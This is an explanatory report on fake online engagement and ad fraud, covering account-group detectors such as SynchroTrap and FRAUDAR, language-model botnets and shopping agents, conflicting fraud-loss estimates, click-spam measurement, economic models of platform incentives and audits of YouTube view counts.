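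CopyCatch works for actions that an account can take only once, such as liking a page. Cao, Yang and colleagues (2014), in *Uncovering Large Groups of Active Malicious Accounts in Online Social Networks*, extended the idea to repeated actions such as logins and photo uploads. In their system, SynchroTrap, two actions match if they share an internet address or a target and happen within, say, an hour of each other. The similarity of two accounts over a week is

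similarity = matching actions ÷ all distinct actions by the two accounts

If each account uploads ten photos and eight of the uploads match, the similarity is 8 ÷ (10 + 10 − 8), or 0.67. SynchroTrap links similar accounts into groups, and Facebook acted only on large groups, using a threshold of 200 accounts. Cao and colleagues think fakers act together because they have a limited number of computers and their customers set deadlines.

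In August 2013 SynchroTrap caught more than two million accounts on Facebook and Instagram, most of which Facebook's other systems had not found. Security staff checked random samples and confirmed that at least 99% of the accounts flagged for each type of action were malicious. Those samples imply that about 9,000 of the two million were false positives. Wrongly flagging 1% of Facebook's 600 million daily users would have affected six million people.

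SynchroTrap caught fewer accounts for fake page likes and Instagram follows after the first month, and the number then levelled off. Cao and colleagues suspect that attackers ran short of accounts or paused, but some may also have learned to avoid the system. SynchroTrap caught between 5% and 15% of the accounts a second time. Some were back in use because their controllers had passed the CAPTCHA or text-message check that Facebook required after the first detection.

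Fakers can avoid SynchroTrap by spreading their actions over more time, addresses or targets, but this costs money and slows delivery. Cao and colleagues prove an upper limit on how many accounts can act on one target without being grouped together. With their example settings of one-hour intervals over a week, that limit has 50 digits, so the proof offers no practical protection, though the true limit may be far lower.

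Another way to hide a group is camouflage, in which fake accounts also follow or review things that nobody paid them to promote. Hooi, Song and colleagues (2016), in *FRAUDAR*, designed a detector that resists this. In its simplest form, it scores a set of accounts and their targets by

score = links inside the set ÷ (accounts + targets)

where a link is a follow, like or review. If 20 fake accounts all follow the same 20 customers, the set has 400 links among 40 members and scores 10. If each fake account also follows 50 celebrities, those links fall outside the set, and the score is still 10. The full version gives less weight to links to popular targets, so that the fans of a famous singer don't stand out. The program starts with everyone and removes the least suspicious member again and again. It then picks whichever of the sets along the way had the highest score.

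Hooi and colleagues partly resolve Google's dilemma by assuming that fakers already know the whole method, so publishing it would tell them nothing new. The researchers calculate how many links a fake group can have before the method is certain to catch it. In a set of TripAdvisor reviews, 50 fake accounts promoting between 100 and 1,000 businesses could post, on average, less than one fake review per business before detection was certain. The limit assumes that at least half of each promoted business's reviews are fake, so a seller of fake reviews whose customers already have many genuine ones could escape it. The limit is also looser in data where honest users form dense groups.

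Hooi and colleagues also ran the program on 1.47 billion follows that other researchers had collected from Twitter in 2009. It found 4,031 accounts that each followed, on average, 68% of the same 4,313 users. Hooi's team mixed a sample of these accounts with a control group that had similar numbers of followers, and labelled them all without knowing which were which. They counted 57% of the sampled accounts as fraudulent, deleted or suspended, compared with 25% of the control group. The other 43% of the sample showed no such signs, so Twitter could hardly have closed all 4,031 accounts on this evidence alone.

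### Which evidence language-model agents weaken

Fakers can write a review in any style, but posting it creates a link between the account and the product, which is harder to disguise than the text. Language models make the text easier to disguise and more convincing, but they don't remove the link.

In 2023 Yang and Menczer found more than 1,000 fake Twitter accounts that used ChatGPT to write posts promoting suspicious cryptocurrency and news websites. According to the Observatory on Social Media's *Anatomy of an AI-powered malicious social botnet*, the best software for recognizing AI-written text could not tell these accounts from people. But the accounts also replied to and retweeted one another, and this coordination could expose them. Yang and Menczer discovered the botnet because some of its accounts had posted ChatGPT's refusals by mistake, so its operators may have been more careless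 than most.

That botnet used ChatGPT mainly for writing. An agent can also keep up a persona and choose its own clicks, so detectors that look for odd tastes or aimless browsing will find less.

The other kinds of evidence depend much less on how well the faker writes or browses. An agent still needs an account, and a good persona doesn't make a phone number or a payment card any cheaper. It also needs a computer and an internet connection. Its customers still want many likes in a short time, such as 1,000 within a few days. CopyCatch doesn't use content, so an agent's likes would count towards CopyCatch's limits just as a script's would.

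Agents might be easier to catch in groups if each one costs more to set up. A persona with months of history is expensive, so its owner will want to use it for many customers, and every job adds another link between it and the owner's other accounts. The owner could use each persona less often, but that would leave fewer sales to cover its cost. An agent could also plan an irregular schedule to hide its timing, but a simple script can do that too.

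Newer evidence is consistent with this but doesn't test it directly. Platforms removed about half of the fake accounts in the NATO centre's 2025 test, up from 13% in 2024, even though convincing AI text was cheap by then. The test can't show how many of the fake accounts used language models, or whether those that did lasted longer. In 2026, researchers used the timing of posts on Moltbook, a social network for AI agents, to help separate agents that ran on a schedule from those that people were prompting. Those agents weren't trying to hide their timing, whereas a seller of fake likes would.

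### Agents that browse and buy for real people

Many detectors treat automation as a sign of fraud. They can therefore flag a genuine purchase when somebody asks an agent to find and buy a kettle, and they can miss fake clicks made by human workers on a click farm.

| | Wants the content or product | Only wants to move a metric |
|---|---|---|
| Person | Ordinary visitor | Click-farm worker |
| Program | Shopping agent working for a buyer | Scripted bot or faker's agent |

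The advertising standards of the Media Rating Council, an American body that audits audience measurement, divide invalid traffic into two classes by how hard it is to detect, so they don't separate a shopping agent from a faker's bot. Routine checks can find general invalid traffic, such as known crawlers and many visits from data centres. Sophisticated invalid traffic, such as clicks from hijacked devices, takes deeper analysis to find.

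A site may have to classify the same visit differently depending on how it uses the data. If an agent loads a page with a banner ad, the advertiser can reasonably object to paying, because no person saw the ad. If the agent then buys a kettle, the sale is real. The agent's clicks are harder to interpret. Suppose kettle A gets 30 clicks in 1,000 impressions and kettle B gets 20, so A's click-through rate is 50% higher. If 100 shopping agents then open both pages to compare them, A has 130 clicks in 1,100 impressions and B has 120. A's lead shrinks to 8%, although nobody has faked anything and shoppers' tastes haven't changed.

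Honest agents can also look like a coordinated group. Thousands of them may run in one company's data centres, use the same browser and, because they run on the same model, choose the same products. Shared addresses and matching choices are among the best evidence against fakers' agents, but they will become less reliable as more people use their own agents.

One remedy is for honest agents to identify themselves. Browsers and crawlers have long sent a name with each request, but anyone can copy it. A digital signature is much harder to forge. The company that runs the agent keeps one of a pair of matching keys secret and publishes the other on its website. The agent uses the secret key to sign parts of each request, such as the address of the site it is visiting and the time. That site uses the published key to check the signature and rejects it if it has expired. The Internet Engineering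 Task Force, an internet standards body, published a standard for such signatures in 2024, and OpenAI's ChatGPT agent uses it.

A valid signature proves which company's agent sent the request, but not what the user wants. A faker could subscribe to the same service and tell the agent to like a song from 500 accounts. The site would receive likes from 500 separate accounts, but the agent's company might notice that one customer controls them all. Signatures therefore help most if the company looks for abuse and acts on complaints.

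Fakers can also leave their requests unsigned and pose as people. Sites can't treat every unsigned visitor as suspicious, because people don't sign their clicks, and some honest agents work inside their owner's browser with the owner's IP address and login. Sites also can't block or ignore all signed agents, because companies would then have no reason to sign their agents' requests, and those agents would be as hard to tell from fakers' agents as they were before signing.

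## What fake engagement costs and how the cost is measured

Suppose somebody with no interest in kettles clicks 100 times on a shop's kettle ad, at $1 a click. If the clicks get past the ad network's filters, the shop pays $100 for nothing. The network's software may also overestimate the ad's popularity and show it in place of ads that people would rather see. The network can tighten its filters, but then it discards more genuine clicks. It can also make visitors prove they are human, which wastes their time. If clicks stop being a reliable sign of interest, the shop and the network need another measure. Most published totals cover only the money advertisers pay for fake engagement.

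### Why estimates of the money lost disagree

Estimates of what advertisers lost in 2025 differ by a factor of five. The lowest is in Spider Labs' *As AI Ad Buying Expands, Global Fraud Losses Hit $32.6 Billion* (2026), and the highest is in Anura's *New Executive Brief Warns CMOs* (2026). Lunio's estimate, reported in Advanced Television's *$63bn lost to IVT across digital advertising in 2025* (2026), falls between them. Modern Diplomacy's *How Ad Fraud Drains Global Advertising Budgets and How to Fight Back* (2026) cites a figure for 2026 from Juniper Research, a market research firm. Fraudlogix's *The State of Ad Fraud 2026* (2026) and FraudScore's *Mid-Year 2026* (2026) focus on the share of traffic that looks fake.

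Industry bodies publish much lower rates. TAG, which certifies companies that follow its anti-fraud rules, published the *European Ad Fraud Savings Report* (2025). The Association of National Advertisers (ANA), an American trade body, publishes quarterly figures on ads its members buy through automated systems, most recently in ANA (2026).

| Source | Estimate | What it counts | Interest |
|---|---|---|---|
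| Anura | $165 billion in 2025; 40% of traffic by June 2026 | Ad fraud worldwide; invalid traffic in its own data | Sells detection |
| Juniper Research, in Modern Diplomacy | Over $100 billion in 2026 | Ad fraud worldwide | Sells market research |
| Lunio, in Advanced Television | $63 billion a year | Any click, impression or conversion without genuine intent | Sells detection |
| Spider Labs | $32.6 billion in 2025 | Ad fraud worldwide | Sells detection |
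| Fraudlogix | 20.64% of impressions in 2025; $37 billion of US spending "at risk" | Impressions that look fraudulent or non-human | Sells detection |
| FraudScore | 54.3% of traffic in the first half of 2026 | Traffic with signs of fraud | Sells detection |
| TAG | €1.56 billion in Europe in 2023 | Invalid traffic in video and display ads | Certifies companies |
| ANA | 0.1% of spending in spring 2026 | Invalid traffic in participating advertisers' purchases | Represents advertisers |

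Estimates of worldwide ad fraud usually multiply the fraud rate in one dataset by total advertising spending. Spider Labs analysed about $6.2 billion of spending, less than 1% of the $750 billion or more that advertisers spent in 2025. It reports a fraud rate of 12.79% for short videos, about 2.7 times the average, which implies an average of about 4.7%. At that rate, $750 billion of spending would include about $36 billion of fraud, which is close to the published total. Anura's total is 22% of the same spending, although Anura found rates of 25 to 28% throughout the year.

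The companies therefore disagree mainly about the rate, and none of the samples is random. Businesses that suspect fraud are more likely to hire a detection company, which could make fraud look more common than it is. The ANA's sample probably makes it look less common. In the first quarter of 2026, ANA's *Programmatic Transparency Benchmark* (2026) covered 66 advertisers who had given access to their records, and such advertisers may watch their spending more closely than most. Definitions also affect the rate. Lunio's includes scrapers, programs that copy web pages and usually have no reason to inflate a metric.

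The rate also depends on whether it is measured before or after filtering. TAG found that 10.36% of European video and display ads were invalid before filtering, compared with 1% in channels where at least one company had a TAG certificate. Both rates can be true of the same ads. For example, if 104 of 1,000 impressions are invalid and filters remove 95 of them before the advertiser pays, 9 of the remaining 905 are invalid, or 1%. Multiplying total spending by the unfiltered rate therefore counts fake impressions that advertisers didn't pay for.

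TAG used the two rates to calculate that industry standards had saved European advertisers €3.45 billion in 2023. It assumed that all €48.3 billion of spending would otherwise have had the higher rate. But €23.2 billion of that spending went to social media platforms, which might have had less fraud than other websites even without TAG. TAG also assumed that Google's ad server handled 54% of the spending on other websites because 54% of publishers in a survey used it. TAG (2026) later listed the saving among its achievements. TAG benefits from low rates in certified channels, much as detection companies benefit from high rates elsewhere. Fraud Blocker, a detection company, displays an older Juniper estimate of $84 billion beside a claim that such tools could recover $23 billion a year.

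Measured rates leave out fakes that nobody detects. Adalytics' *On pre-bid bot detection and filtration* checked how Integral Ad Science, a verification company, labelled visits by known bots. Integral Ad Science's tool labelled 17% of visits by openly declared bots as human, and 77% of visits by undeclared ones. If a detector misses 77% of fakes, the true number is more than four times what it catches. Adalytics works for advertisers, and it tested only one company's tool, on bots that weren't built for fraud, so this multiple doesn't apply to the whole industry. Detectors can also inflate a rate by flagging real impressions as fake. If 1% of impressions are fake and a detector catches them all but also flags 5% of the real ones, it reports a rate of about 6%.

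Estimates disagreed just as widely a few years ago. TAG cites a projection by the ANA and the detection company White Ops that worldwide losses would reach €5.1 billion in 2019. Adalytics quotes a Juniper study from the same year that put the cost at $51 million a day, or about $19 billion a year. The Methbot and 3ve schemes together collected about $36 million, or 0.02% of Anura's total for 2025. Prosecutors catch only some schemes, so Anura's total could be right, but investigators have traced very little of the money in these estimates.

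### Measuring click spam from outside the networks

An advertiser can estimate the share of worthless clicks without relying on an ad network or a detection company. Dave, Guha and Zhang (2012), in *Measuring and Fingerprinting Click-Spam in Ad Networks*, tried this with ads they bought from ten networks, including Google, Bing and Facebook. They measured click spam, meaning charged clicks from visitors with no interest in the advertiser's site. Click spam includes fraudulent clicks, accidental clicks and clicks by people whom a website tricked.

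Nobody can observe interest directly, so Dave and colleagues varied how easily people who clicked on an ad could reach the advertiser's page, known as the landing page. Some ads led straight there, while others first required visitors to wait five seconds, click a link or solve a CAPTCHA. The researchers assumed that interested people would more often take the extra step. They counted visitors as engaged if they stayed on the landing page for at least five seconds and moved the mouse. They also ran control ads made of five random words. Hardly anyone would click on these out of interest, so the researchers used them to measure how many uninterested clickers got past the extra step.

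Here is the calculation with made-up numbers. An ad gets 1,000 clicks that lead straight to the landing page, and 100 of these visitors are engaged. A copy of the ad adds the extra step, and 240 visitors get past it, of whom 40 are engaged. The random-word ad, shown equally often, gets 80 visitors past the same step. That suggests that 80 of the 240 were uninterested and 160 were interested. Since 40 of those 160 were engaged, an interested visitor has a 25% chance of being engaged. The 100 engaged visitors who came directly then imply 400 interested ones, so the other 600 clicks, or 60%, were spam. In general,

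interested share = (engaged direct visitors ÷ direct clicks) × (interested visitors past the step ÷ engaged visitors past the step)

This works only if the extra step doesn't put off the people who complete it and if spammers click on an ad made of random words as often as on a normal ad.

Dave and colleagues ran 216 ads for up to 50 days, aimed at people interested in celebrities, yoga or lawnmowers. The ads received 26 million impressions and 85,000 clicks, and the networks charged for only 17,000 of them. The researchers did not want to embarrass the networks, so they hid the names in most results and published relative rates. An advertiser can therefore learn from the study how to compare networks, but not which one to avoid.

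On search ads, the researchers' estimates came close to the share of clicks that Google and Bing had charged for. The celebrity ad was an exception, with more than 50 clicks from sites associated with malware that hijacks searches. The network had charged for at least 48 of them, and the figures matched once the researchers subtracted these. The match is limited evidence that the method works, because the researchers assumed that Google and Bing already caught most spam on search ads and tested the method against those companies' figures.

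The networks seemed to miss more spam on other websites and on Facebook, and the results for mobile ads were the worst. One mobile network charged for over a third of clicks, although more than 95% of its visitors left within a second. On another, people clicked on an ad made of random words about as often as on the normal ad, so the formula estimated that nearly 100% of clicks were spam. These mobile estimates are shaky because the method needs about 25 engaged visitors, and even the celebrity ad attracted fewer than 20.

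The random-word ads gave stronger evidence that networks missed fraud. Dave and colleagues traced 26% of the clicks on these ads at the better-known networks and found that all of those were fraudulent. The networks had discounted only 6 to 20% of the clicks.

The method misses some wasted ad spending. People who mistyped the address of ICICI, an Indian bank, could land on an unused web domain that automatically clicked on the bank's own ad and sent them to the right site. These visitors behaved like interested customers because they were, but the bank paid for clicks from people who were already trying to reach its site.

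Language-model agents could weaken the method further. An agent could skip the random-word ad, just as it could skip Haddadi's bluff ads, and still pass every test on the normal ad. The formula would then count the agent as an interested visitor and underestimate the spam.

### What models learn from bad clicks and fake conversions

Platforms have published little about how much fake engagement harms the models they use. The closest evidence concerns accidental clicks, such as when someone touches an ad while trying to scroll. *You Must Have Clicked on this Ad by Mistake!* (2018) describes a test at Yahoo on several mobile apps. Yahoo trained a new model on data that excluded clicks followed by very short visits, then ran it on about 1.8% of the apps' ad traffic. The new model estimated click-through rates better than the old one.

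*Unbiased Filtering Of Accidental Clicks in Verizon Media Native Advertising* (2023) compares two models at Verizon Media, which owned Yahoo at the time. Each model served 1% of the company's native ad traffic for 11 days, and the one that filtered out accidental clicks earned 1.18% more per thousand impressions. Deliberate fake clicks could do more damage than accidental ones, because a faker aims them at chosen ads, or less, if the network removes most of them before training.

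Advertisers face a similar risk when they let software set their bids. The software learns which clicks lead to conversions, such as completed contact forms, and bids more for similar clicks. Suppose an insurance broker spends $1,000 on each of two websites, at $1 a click. Site A brings 20 genuine enquiries. Site B brings 10 genuine ones, plus 30 from a bot that fills in the form to make the site's traffic look valuable. The software counts twice as many enquiries from B and moves the whole budget there.

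| | Budget split equally | Everything on site B |
|---|---|---|
| Reported enquiries | 60 | 80 |
| Genuine enquiries | 30 | 20 |
| Reported cost per enquiry | $33 | $25 |
| Cost per genuine enquiry | $67 | $100 |

The broker's reports improve while the results get worse. Spider Labs warns that fraud can train campaigns in this way, and it found fraud rates up to twice as high in AI-optimized campaigns as in average ones. But automated campaigns may also buy ads on a wider range of websites, which could raise the fraud rate even if the bidding software learned nothing from the fraud. EMARKETER's *AI-powered ad fraud distorts campaign data as invalid traffic hits 40%* (2026) repeats Anura's claim that fraud reached 90% on one ad-buying platform. Neither claim comes with a comparison of bidding software trained with and without fake conversions.

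Google's *Performance Max best practices for lead generation* advises advertisers who use its automated campaigns to pick a goal as close as possible to a sale. Google also offers extra protection against invalid enquiries to advertisers who choose certain goals. It evidently considers fake enquiries a problem, though its advice doesn't show how large the problem is. Sales are harder to fake than enquiries, but rarer. If one in ten genuine enquiries leads to a sale, site A produces two sales per 1,000 clicks and site B produces one, which is too little data to tell them apart. Google recommends a goal with at least 15 conversions, and site A would need about 7,500 clicks to reach that many sales.

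The harm that fake engagement does to ranking and bidding models in daily use is therefore mostly inferred from how the models learn, from offline experiments and from accidental clicks.

### Genuine clicks discarded and visitors turned away

When fakes are rare, even an accurate detector can discard more genuine actions than fake ones, but platforms seldom reveal how many genuine actions they discard. Rejecting a genuine ad click shifts money from the publisher and the ad network to the advertiser. Suppose a network wrongly rejects 1% of a million genuine clicks priced at 50 cents each, of which publishers would have received 35 cents. The publishers lose $3,500 and the network loses $1,500, while the advertisers get 10,000 visitors free.

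Extra checks can also drive people away. In the study by Dave and colleagues, 29% of clicks on the celebrity ad got past the page that asked visitors to click a link, 13% got past the five-second wait and 4% got past the CAPTCHA. Many of the visitors who left were bots or had never been interested. But about the same share of clicks on the random-word ad got past the CAPTCHA, so it seems to have turned away interested visitors about as often as uninterested ones. Checks may drive away fewer people who are logging in to an account they already use, since they will probably put up with more for that than to see a page they found through an ad.

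People who stay lose time, which estimates based on advertising budgets leave out. If a million people each spend ten seconds on a CAPTCHA, they lose about 2,800 hours in total.

### Metrics discounted or replaced

The simplest way to correct a metric is to subtract the known fakes. Google's *Description of Methodology* lists invalid impressions and invalid views separately from ordinary counts. Subtraction removes only the fakes a platform recognizes, so the platform may prefer to change what it measures.

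YouTube added watch time to its targets in 2012, but mainly to deal with clickbait, so the change isn't good evidence of what fraud costs. But watch time can be more expensive to fake than clicks. A hired worker can make 360 clicks an hour but watch only six ten-minute videos, unless the worker uses several phones at once. Bots can play many videos in parallel, so the change probably raises the cost of using bots less.

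App makers often pay an ad network for installs that follow a click on an ad, and a tracking company may match clicks to installs by comparing features of the devices. VentureBeat's *Install fraud is threatening the app economy* describes what happened when one company made its matching stricter. At some ad networks, the share of clicks matched to an install fell about tenfold, the same factor by which the matching had improved. Genuine matches should mostly have survived, so the matches that disappeared had occurred by chance. The networks had sent hundreds of millions of clicks for a single app, and some happened to match people who installed it of their own accord. Those installs were real, so bidding software that learned from them would have favoured the networks that sent the most fake clicks.

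Advertisers can also use the ANA's price per thousand impressions, which it calculates after excluding fraud, ads that nobody could see or measure, and ads on sites that exist mainly to carry advertising. In the second quarter of 2026, the half of its advertisers with the worse results paid less than the other half per thousand impressions before these exclusions ($6.55 against $7.90), but more after them ($13.80 against $11.94).

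Detected fraud accounts for very little of this discount. Of every $100 that the ANA's advertisers spent, $45.10 went to impressions that passed, $27.20 to transaction costs, $10.10 to ads that people could not see and 10 cents to invalid traffic. The remaining $17.50 went to ads that nobody could measure or that ran on sites made for advertising. These categories can overlap. A detector might class the zero-height ads that Springborn and Barford bought as fraud if it recognized the scheme, or as impossible to see if it checked only their size. The unmeasured ads may also include fraud, so fraud's true share of spending could be well above 0.1%.

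## Why platforms remove some fake engagement and leave the rest

An advertising network gets paid for every fake click it fails to catch, so critics conclude that it has little reason to look hard for them. Defenders reply that advertisers notice when clicks don't lead to sales and lower their bids, so a network with many fake clicks earns less per click and loses business to rivals with fewer of them. In 2006 Google's chief executive, Eric Schmidt, called the market self-correcting and said there was "a perfect economic solution, which is to let it happen". Wilbur and Zhu quote this remark in *Click Fraud*, alongside one from Google's finance chief, who had said a year earlier that click fraud threatened the company's business model.

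### How lower bids can cancel out fake clicks

Suppose a real click is worth $1.00 to an advertiser, and a network delivers 25 fake clicks with every 100 real ones. An advertiser who knows this will bid at most 80 cents per click, because only 80% of the clicks are real. At that price, the 125 clicks cost $100, the same as 100 real clicks at $1.00, so the network earns nothing extra from the fakes.

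The network gains only if advertisers underestimate the fake share. If they think it is 10%, they bid 90 cents and pay $112.50 for the same 125 clicks. If they think it is 30%, they bid 70 cents and the network collects $87.50. A network that advertisers distrust therefore loses money on its real clicks too. It would like to prove that its filters work, but publishing them would help fakers.

Honest publishers lose money even when advertisers guess correctly. If the network passes on 70% of the $100, honest publishers get $56 and the fakers get $14. Without the fakers, the honest publishers would have received all $70.

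The argument also assumes that advertisers know what their clicks are worth. In *Revealed Preference and Welfare Considerations in Online Advertising Markets*, Wilbur (2023) doubts that most of them do, because the people who buy the ads may have different incentives from the company that pays, and because it is hard to tell whether an ad caused a sale. Wilbur makes a partial exception for advertisers who buy their own ads, aim for measurable results and try to estimate the extra sales their ads produce. The insurance broker whose software counted a bot's enquiries as real would have overvalued those clicks and raised its bids for the worst traffic.

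### When advertisers can't predict the number of fakes

Wilbur and Zhu turned the argument into a model with one search engine, one ad slot and two advertisers. The higher bidder gets the slot and pays the other's bid for each click. It also sets a budget, and if the budget runs out, its rival takes over the slot for free. If V is the value of holding the slot for the whole period, and both advertisers know how many fakes to expect, then

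bid = V ÷ (real clicks + fake clicks)

The winner of the ad slot pays the runner-up's bid for every click, real or fake. The runner-up bids less when it expects fake clicks, so they don't change the search engine's revenue. If the slot brings 100 real clicks and is worth $80 to the runner-up, the runner-up bids 80 cents per click without fakes and 64 cents with 25 fakes. The search engine collects $80 either way, though its profit may fall if it has to pay other websites for the fake clicks.

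The result changes if the advertisers can't predict how many fakes there will be each month. Suppose there are none in three months out of four and 100 in the fourth, which still averages 25 a month. The table shows the model's results for these made-up numbers.

| Fake clicks per month | Value of the slot to each advertiser | Search engine's average revenue |
|---|---|---|
| None | $80 and $80 | $80.00 |
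| Always 25 | $80 and $80 | $80.00 |
| 0 or 100 | $80 and $80 | $60.00 |
| 0 or 100 | $200 and $80 | $87.50 |

In the third row, the winner protects itself by budgeting for only 100 clicks. In a bad month about half of these are fake, and the loser gets the other 50 real clicks free. Since losing has some value, neither advertiser bids more than 60 cents.

In the last row, the runner-up bids 70 cents because it could limit its losses in the same way if it won. But the winner values the slot so highly that it sets no limit, and pays 70 cents for an average of 125 clicks.

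The search engine therefore has good reason to remove fake clicks where similar advertisers compete closely, as they may for a general term such as "hotel". It can gain from filtering less strictly where one advertiser values the slot far more than anyone else, such as a hotel chain bidding on its own name. Wilbur and Zhu had no data on whether search engines filter clicks differently in the two kinds of auction.

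They also considered rivals who click to drain the winner's budget. If the winner knows how many other fake clicks to expect, it sets a budget too large to drain, and the rival doesn't try. If the winner doesn't know, draining the budget can be profitable, and the search engine's revenue can rise or fall. In the extreme case where fake clicks cost nothing, the rival clicks without limit and bids fall to zero.

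They also find that even a known number of fake clicks can raise the search engine's revenue when it ranks ads by bid times clicks. This result depends on an unusual price rule, in which the winner pays the runner-up's bid without any adjustment for click-through rates. The auction that Immorlica and colleagues analyse includes that adjustment, and a known number of fake clicks cancels out again.

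### Competition between advertising networks

In *Competition and Fraud in Online Advertising Markets*, Mungamuru and Weis (2008) model several competing ad networks and conclude that the networks have an incentive to fight fraud aggressively. Weis, who worked at Google, says in the summary of a talk on the model that a network with better filters can gain a competitive advantage. Wilbur and Zhu doubted that competition would solve the problem. They expected advertisers to buy from every search engine that made them a profit, and no search engine could prove that its filters were better.

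Dritsoula and Musacchio, in *A Game of Clicks*, describe the assumptions behind a longer version of the Mungamuru–Weis model. Many advertisers compete for each place, and they adjust their bids to keep the same return on their money. A network can catch more fakes only by discarding more real clicks:

share of fakes caught = (share of real clicks discarded)^α

where α lies between 0 and 1, and a lower value means a better filter. If a network discards 1% of real clicks, it catches about 40% of fakes when α is 0.2 but only 4% when α is 0.7.

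Honest publishers have a reason to move to an ad network with better filters, because they receive a larger share of its payments. With 100 real and 25 fake clicks, publishers with real visitors receive 80% of the payments. If the network removes 20 of the fake clicks, they receive 95% (100 out of 105). Since advertisers adjust their bids, total payments stay the same and the extra money comes from the publishers with fake clicks.

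Mungamuru and his co-authors worked out each network's best response to a given situation, but not where the competition would end. Dritsoula and Musacchio found that two competing networks would both end up filtering as strictly as possible and then compete on the share they pay publishers, and the one worse at filtering would pay more.

Filtering "as strictly as possible" literally means rejecting nearly every click, real or fake. In the model, networks lose no money by doing this, because advertisers still get the visitors behind the rejected clicks and bid more for the few clicks they pay for. But a network that charged for only one real click in a hundred would need advertisers to pay $100 for it to match the revenue from charging $1 for each. Few advertisers would do that, so the model gives a reason why networks might tighten their filters but doesn't show how far they should go.

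*An Economic Analysis of Online Ad Fraud Deterrence* (Chen, Kumar and Ray, 2026) presents the newest model, which counts false positives as a cost. The network chooses how strict its filter is and how much it pays publishers. Advertisers scale their bids by the share of charged traffic that is real, as in the $1.00 example. When detection and faking both improve, the network should become stricter but may also have to pay publishers more. For example, if it wrongly discards 5% of an honest publisher's clicks, it must pay about 5.3% more for each remaining click to make up the loss.

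Removing dishonest publishers doesn't always help. George Mason University's *Online ad fraud is a feature, not a bug* (2026) quotes Chen as explaining that a network with fewer of them may relax its filter, which encourages the rest to fake much more. The network in this model leaves some fraud alone because removing more would also remove too many real clicks, not because advertisers haven't noticed it.

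In most of the models, a network gains little from fakes that advertisers can predict. The models differ in how much advertisers know and whether they can advertise elsewhere. None of them includes measurements of how a real network behaves.

### YouTube's public count and its bills

Researchers can test a platform by comparing the fakes it recognizes with the fakes it charges for. Marciel, Cuevas and colleagues did this in *Understanding the Detection of View Fraud in Video Content Portals* (2016), using a program to watch videos they had uploaded themselves. They gave the videos meaningless names so that hardly anyone else would find them. 209 such videos left alone on YouTube for three months drew only 21 views in total.

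The program first watched a video 100, 400 or 500 times a day from a single IP address. In records of millions of real YouTube sessions, no address had watched one video more than 100 times in a day, so these fakes should have been easy to catch. YouTube's public counter rejected nearly all of them. Dailymotion counted almost all of the fake views at 100 a day, 93% at 400 and 85% at 500. Vimeo, Myvideo.de and TV UOL caught less than 5% even at 500 a day.

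The researchers also recruited people to watch the videos. YouTube rejected 2.4% of the views from volunteers who came through social media and 10.3% of those from paid workers. Dailymotion rejected about 11% of the volunteers' views and 12% of the paid workers'. The researchers counted all the rejected views as false positives, but people who watch only because they are paid are a kind of fake audience, so YouTube may have been right to reject some of their views.

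YouTube's filter for public view counts relied heavily on IP addresses. It counted every view if one address watched the same video up to eight times a day, and none if it watched more than 30 times. Fake views spread across several addresses mostly got through, with more than 73% counted when 10, 20 or 40 addresses each watched a video three times a day. Fakes were also harder to catch on a busy shared network. On one such network, YouTube typically counted 60% of the fakes on working days but almost none on weekends and holidays, when there was little real traffic to hide them.

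YouTube was much less strict about which views earned advertising money than about which views it counted publicly. The program watched videos and their ads to the end 20 times a day from a single address. YouTube included 7% of these views in its public count but treated 82% as views that earned money. Dailymotion was stricter about paid views, counting 97% publicly and 72% as paid. Because the program watched both the ad and the video to the end, YouTube's gap can't be the result of people watching the ad and skipping the video, which is how its support staff had explained such gaps.

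The researchers bought ads on their own videos so that they could see the bills. Their first campaigns on such obscure videos had failed, so they had to bid €10 to €15 per view, although Google recommended 4 to 5 cents. The ads ran on four videos, one of them in two separate trials.

| Video | Ad views charged at first | Views on the public counter | Outcome |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 31 | 18 | No refund |
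| 2 | 60 | 7 | No refund |
| 3 | 178 | 147 | Refunded |
| 4 (two trials) | 15 and 17 | 0 | Refunded |

The best-known result comes from the first two videos, which the program watched 150 times, according to the university's press release, *Internet video portals do not control views well* (2016). YouTube's public counter showed 25 views, and Google charged the researchers for 91, a total of €5.65. Google therefore charged for at least 66 views that the public counter left out.

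In the other trials, YouTube noticed the fake views within five days, suspended the account collecting the advertising money and refunded €4.85. Across all the trials, it refunded 210 of the 301 ad views. Google's policy was to give credit for invalid clicks that it discovered within two months. More than eight months had passed for the first two videos, so a later refund was unlikely. The unusually high bids may have made the researchers' campaigns easier to notice than ordinary fraud.

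Marciel and colleagues report that YouTube wrote to them and accepted their results as valid. When an earlier version of the paper appeared in 2015, Google told journalists that it filtered out the vast majority of invalid traffic before charging advertisers. Both statements can be true, since a test with a few hundred views can reveal a gap but not how much of Google's business it affects. The result is also a decade old, and YouTube may have changed both counts since then.

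Google may have had a good reason to require stronger evidence before rejecting a view for billing than for the public count. If the public counter wrongly rejects a real view, the uploader loses one view. If the billing system does, the uploader and Google both lose money. Charging first and refunding later also makes it harder for fakers to learn the detection rules. But the advertiser pays for fake views until someone detects them, and gets no refund if nobody does.

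YouTube's corrections to public view counts can also come late. *Doing data science with platforms crumbs* (Castaldo, Frasca and colleagues, 2022) recorded hourly view counts for 270,133 videos from French news and political channels, following each for a week. It estimated that YouTube removed about 22.5 million views, or 0.5% of the total, from 61% of the videos. Only about a tenth of the removals came before a video had received 80% of its real views, and 54% came after it had stopped receiving any.

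Removing fake views late would keep the final count accurate but still let them influence recommendations, much as Amazon's late deletions let sellers profit from bought reviews. Channels with more fake views had more real ones, but Castaldo and colleagues could not tell which caused which because they saw when YouTube removed views, not when the views had arrived. YouTube may also ignore suspicious views when recommending videos, before it corrects the public view count.

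### User counts and revenue from fraudulent advertisers

Nobody bids for a like or a follower, so the bid-discount argument doesn't apply directly to most fake engagement. But advertisers and investors care how many users a platform has, and fake accounts raise that number. In July 2018 Twitter reported that it had lost a million monthly users, partly because of its work against spam and abuse, and forecast a further decline. Its shares fell by about a fifth in a day. Investors may have been reacting to slower growth overall, but a manager could easily conclude that removing accounts hurts the share price.

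Platforms also estimate how many of their own users are fake. Twitter told investors for years that fewer than 5% of the daily users it counted were false or spam accounts. Elon Musk disputed this figure in 2022 while trying to get out of buying the company, but he completed the purchase before a court ruled on the matter.

The most detailed evidence on how a platform weighs revenue against removal concerns fraudulent ads, which differ from fake engagement because the advertiser pays the platform and real people see the ads. Reuters' *Meta is earning a fortune on a deluge of fraudulent ads* reported in November 2025 that Meta had internally projected that ads for scams and banned goods would bring in about 10% of its 2024 revenue, or $16 billion.

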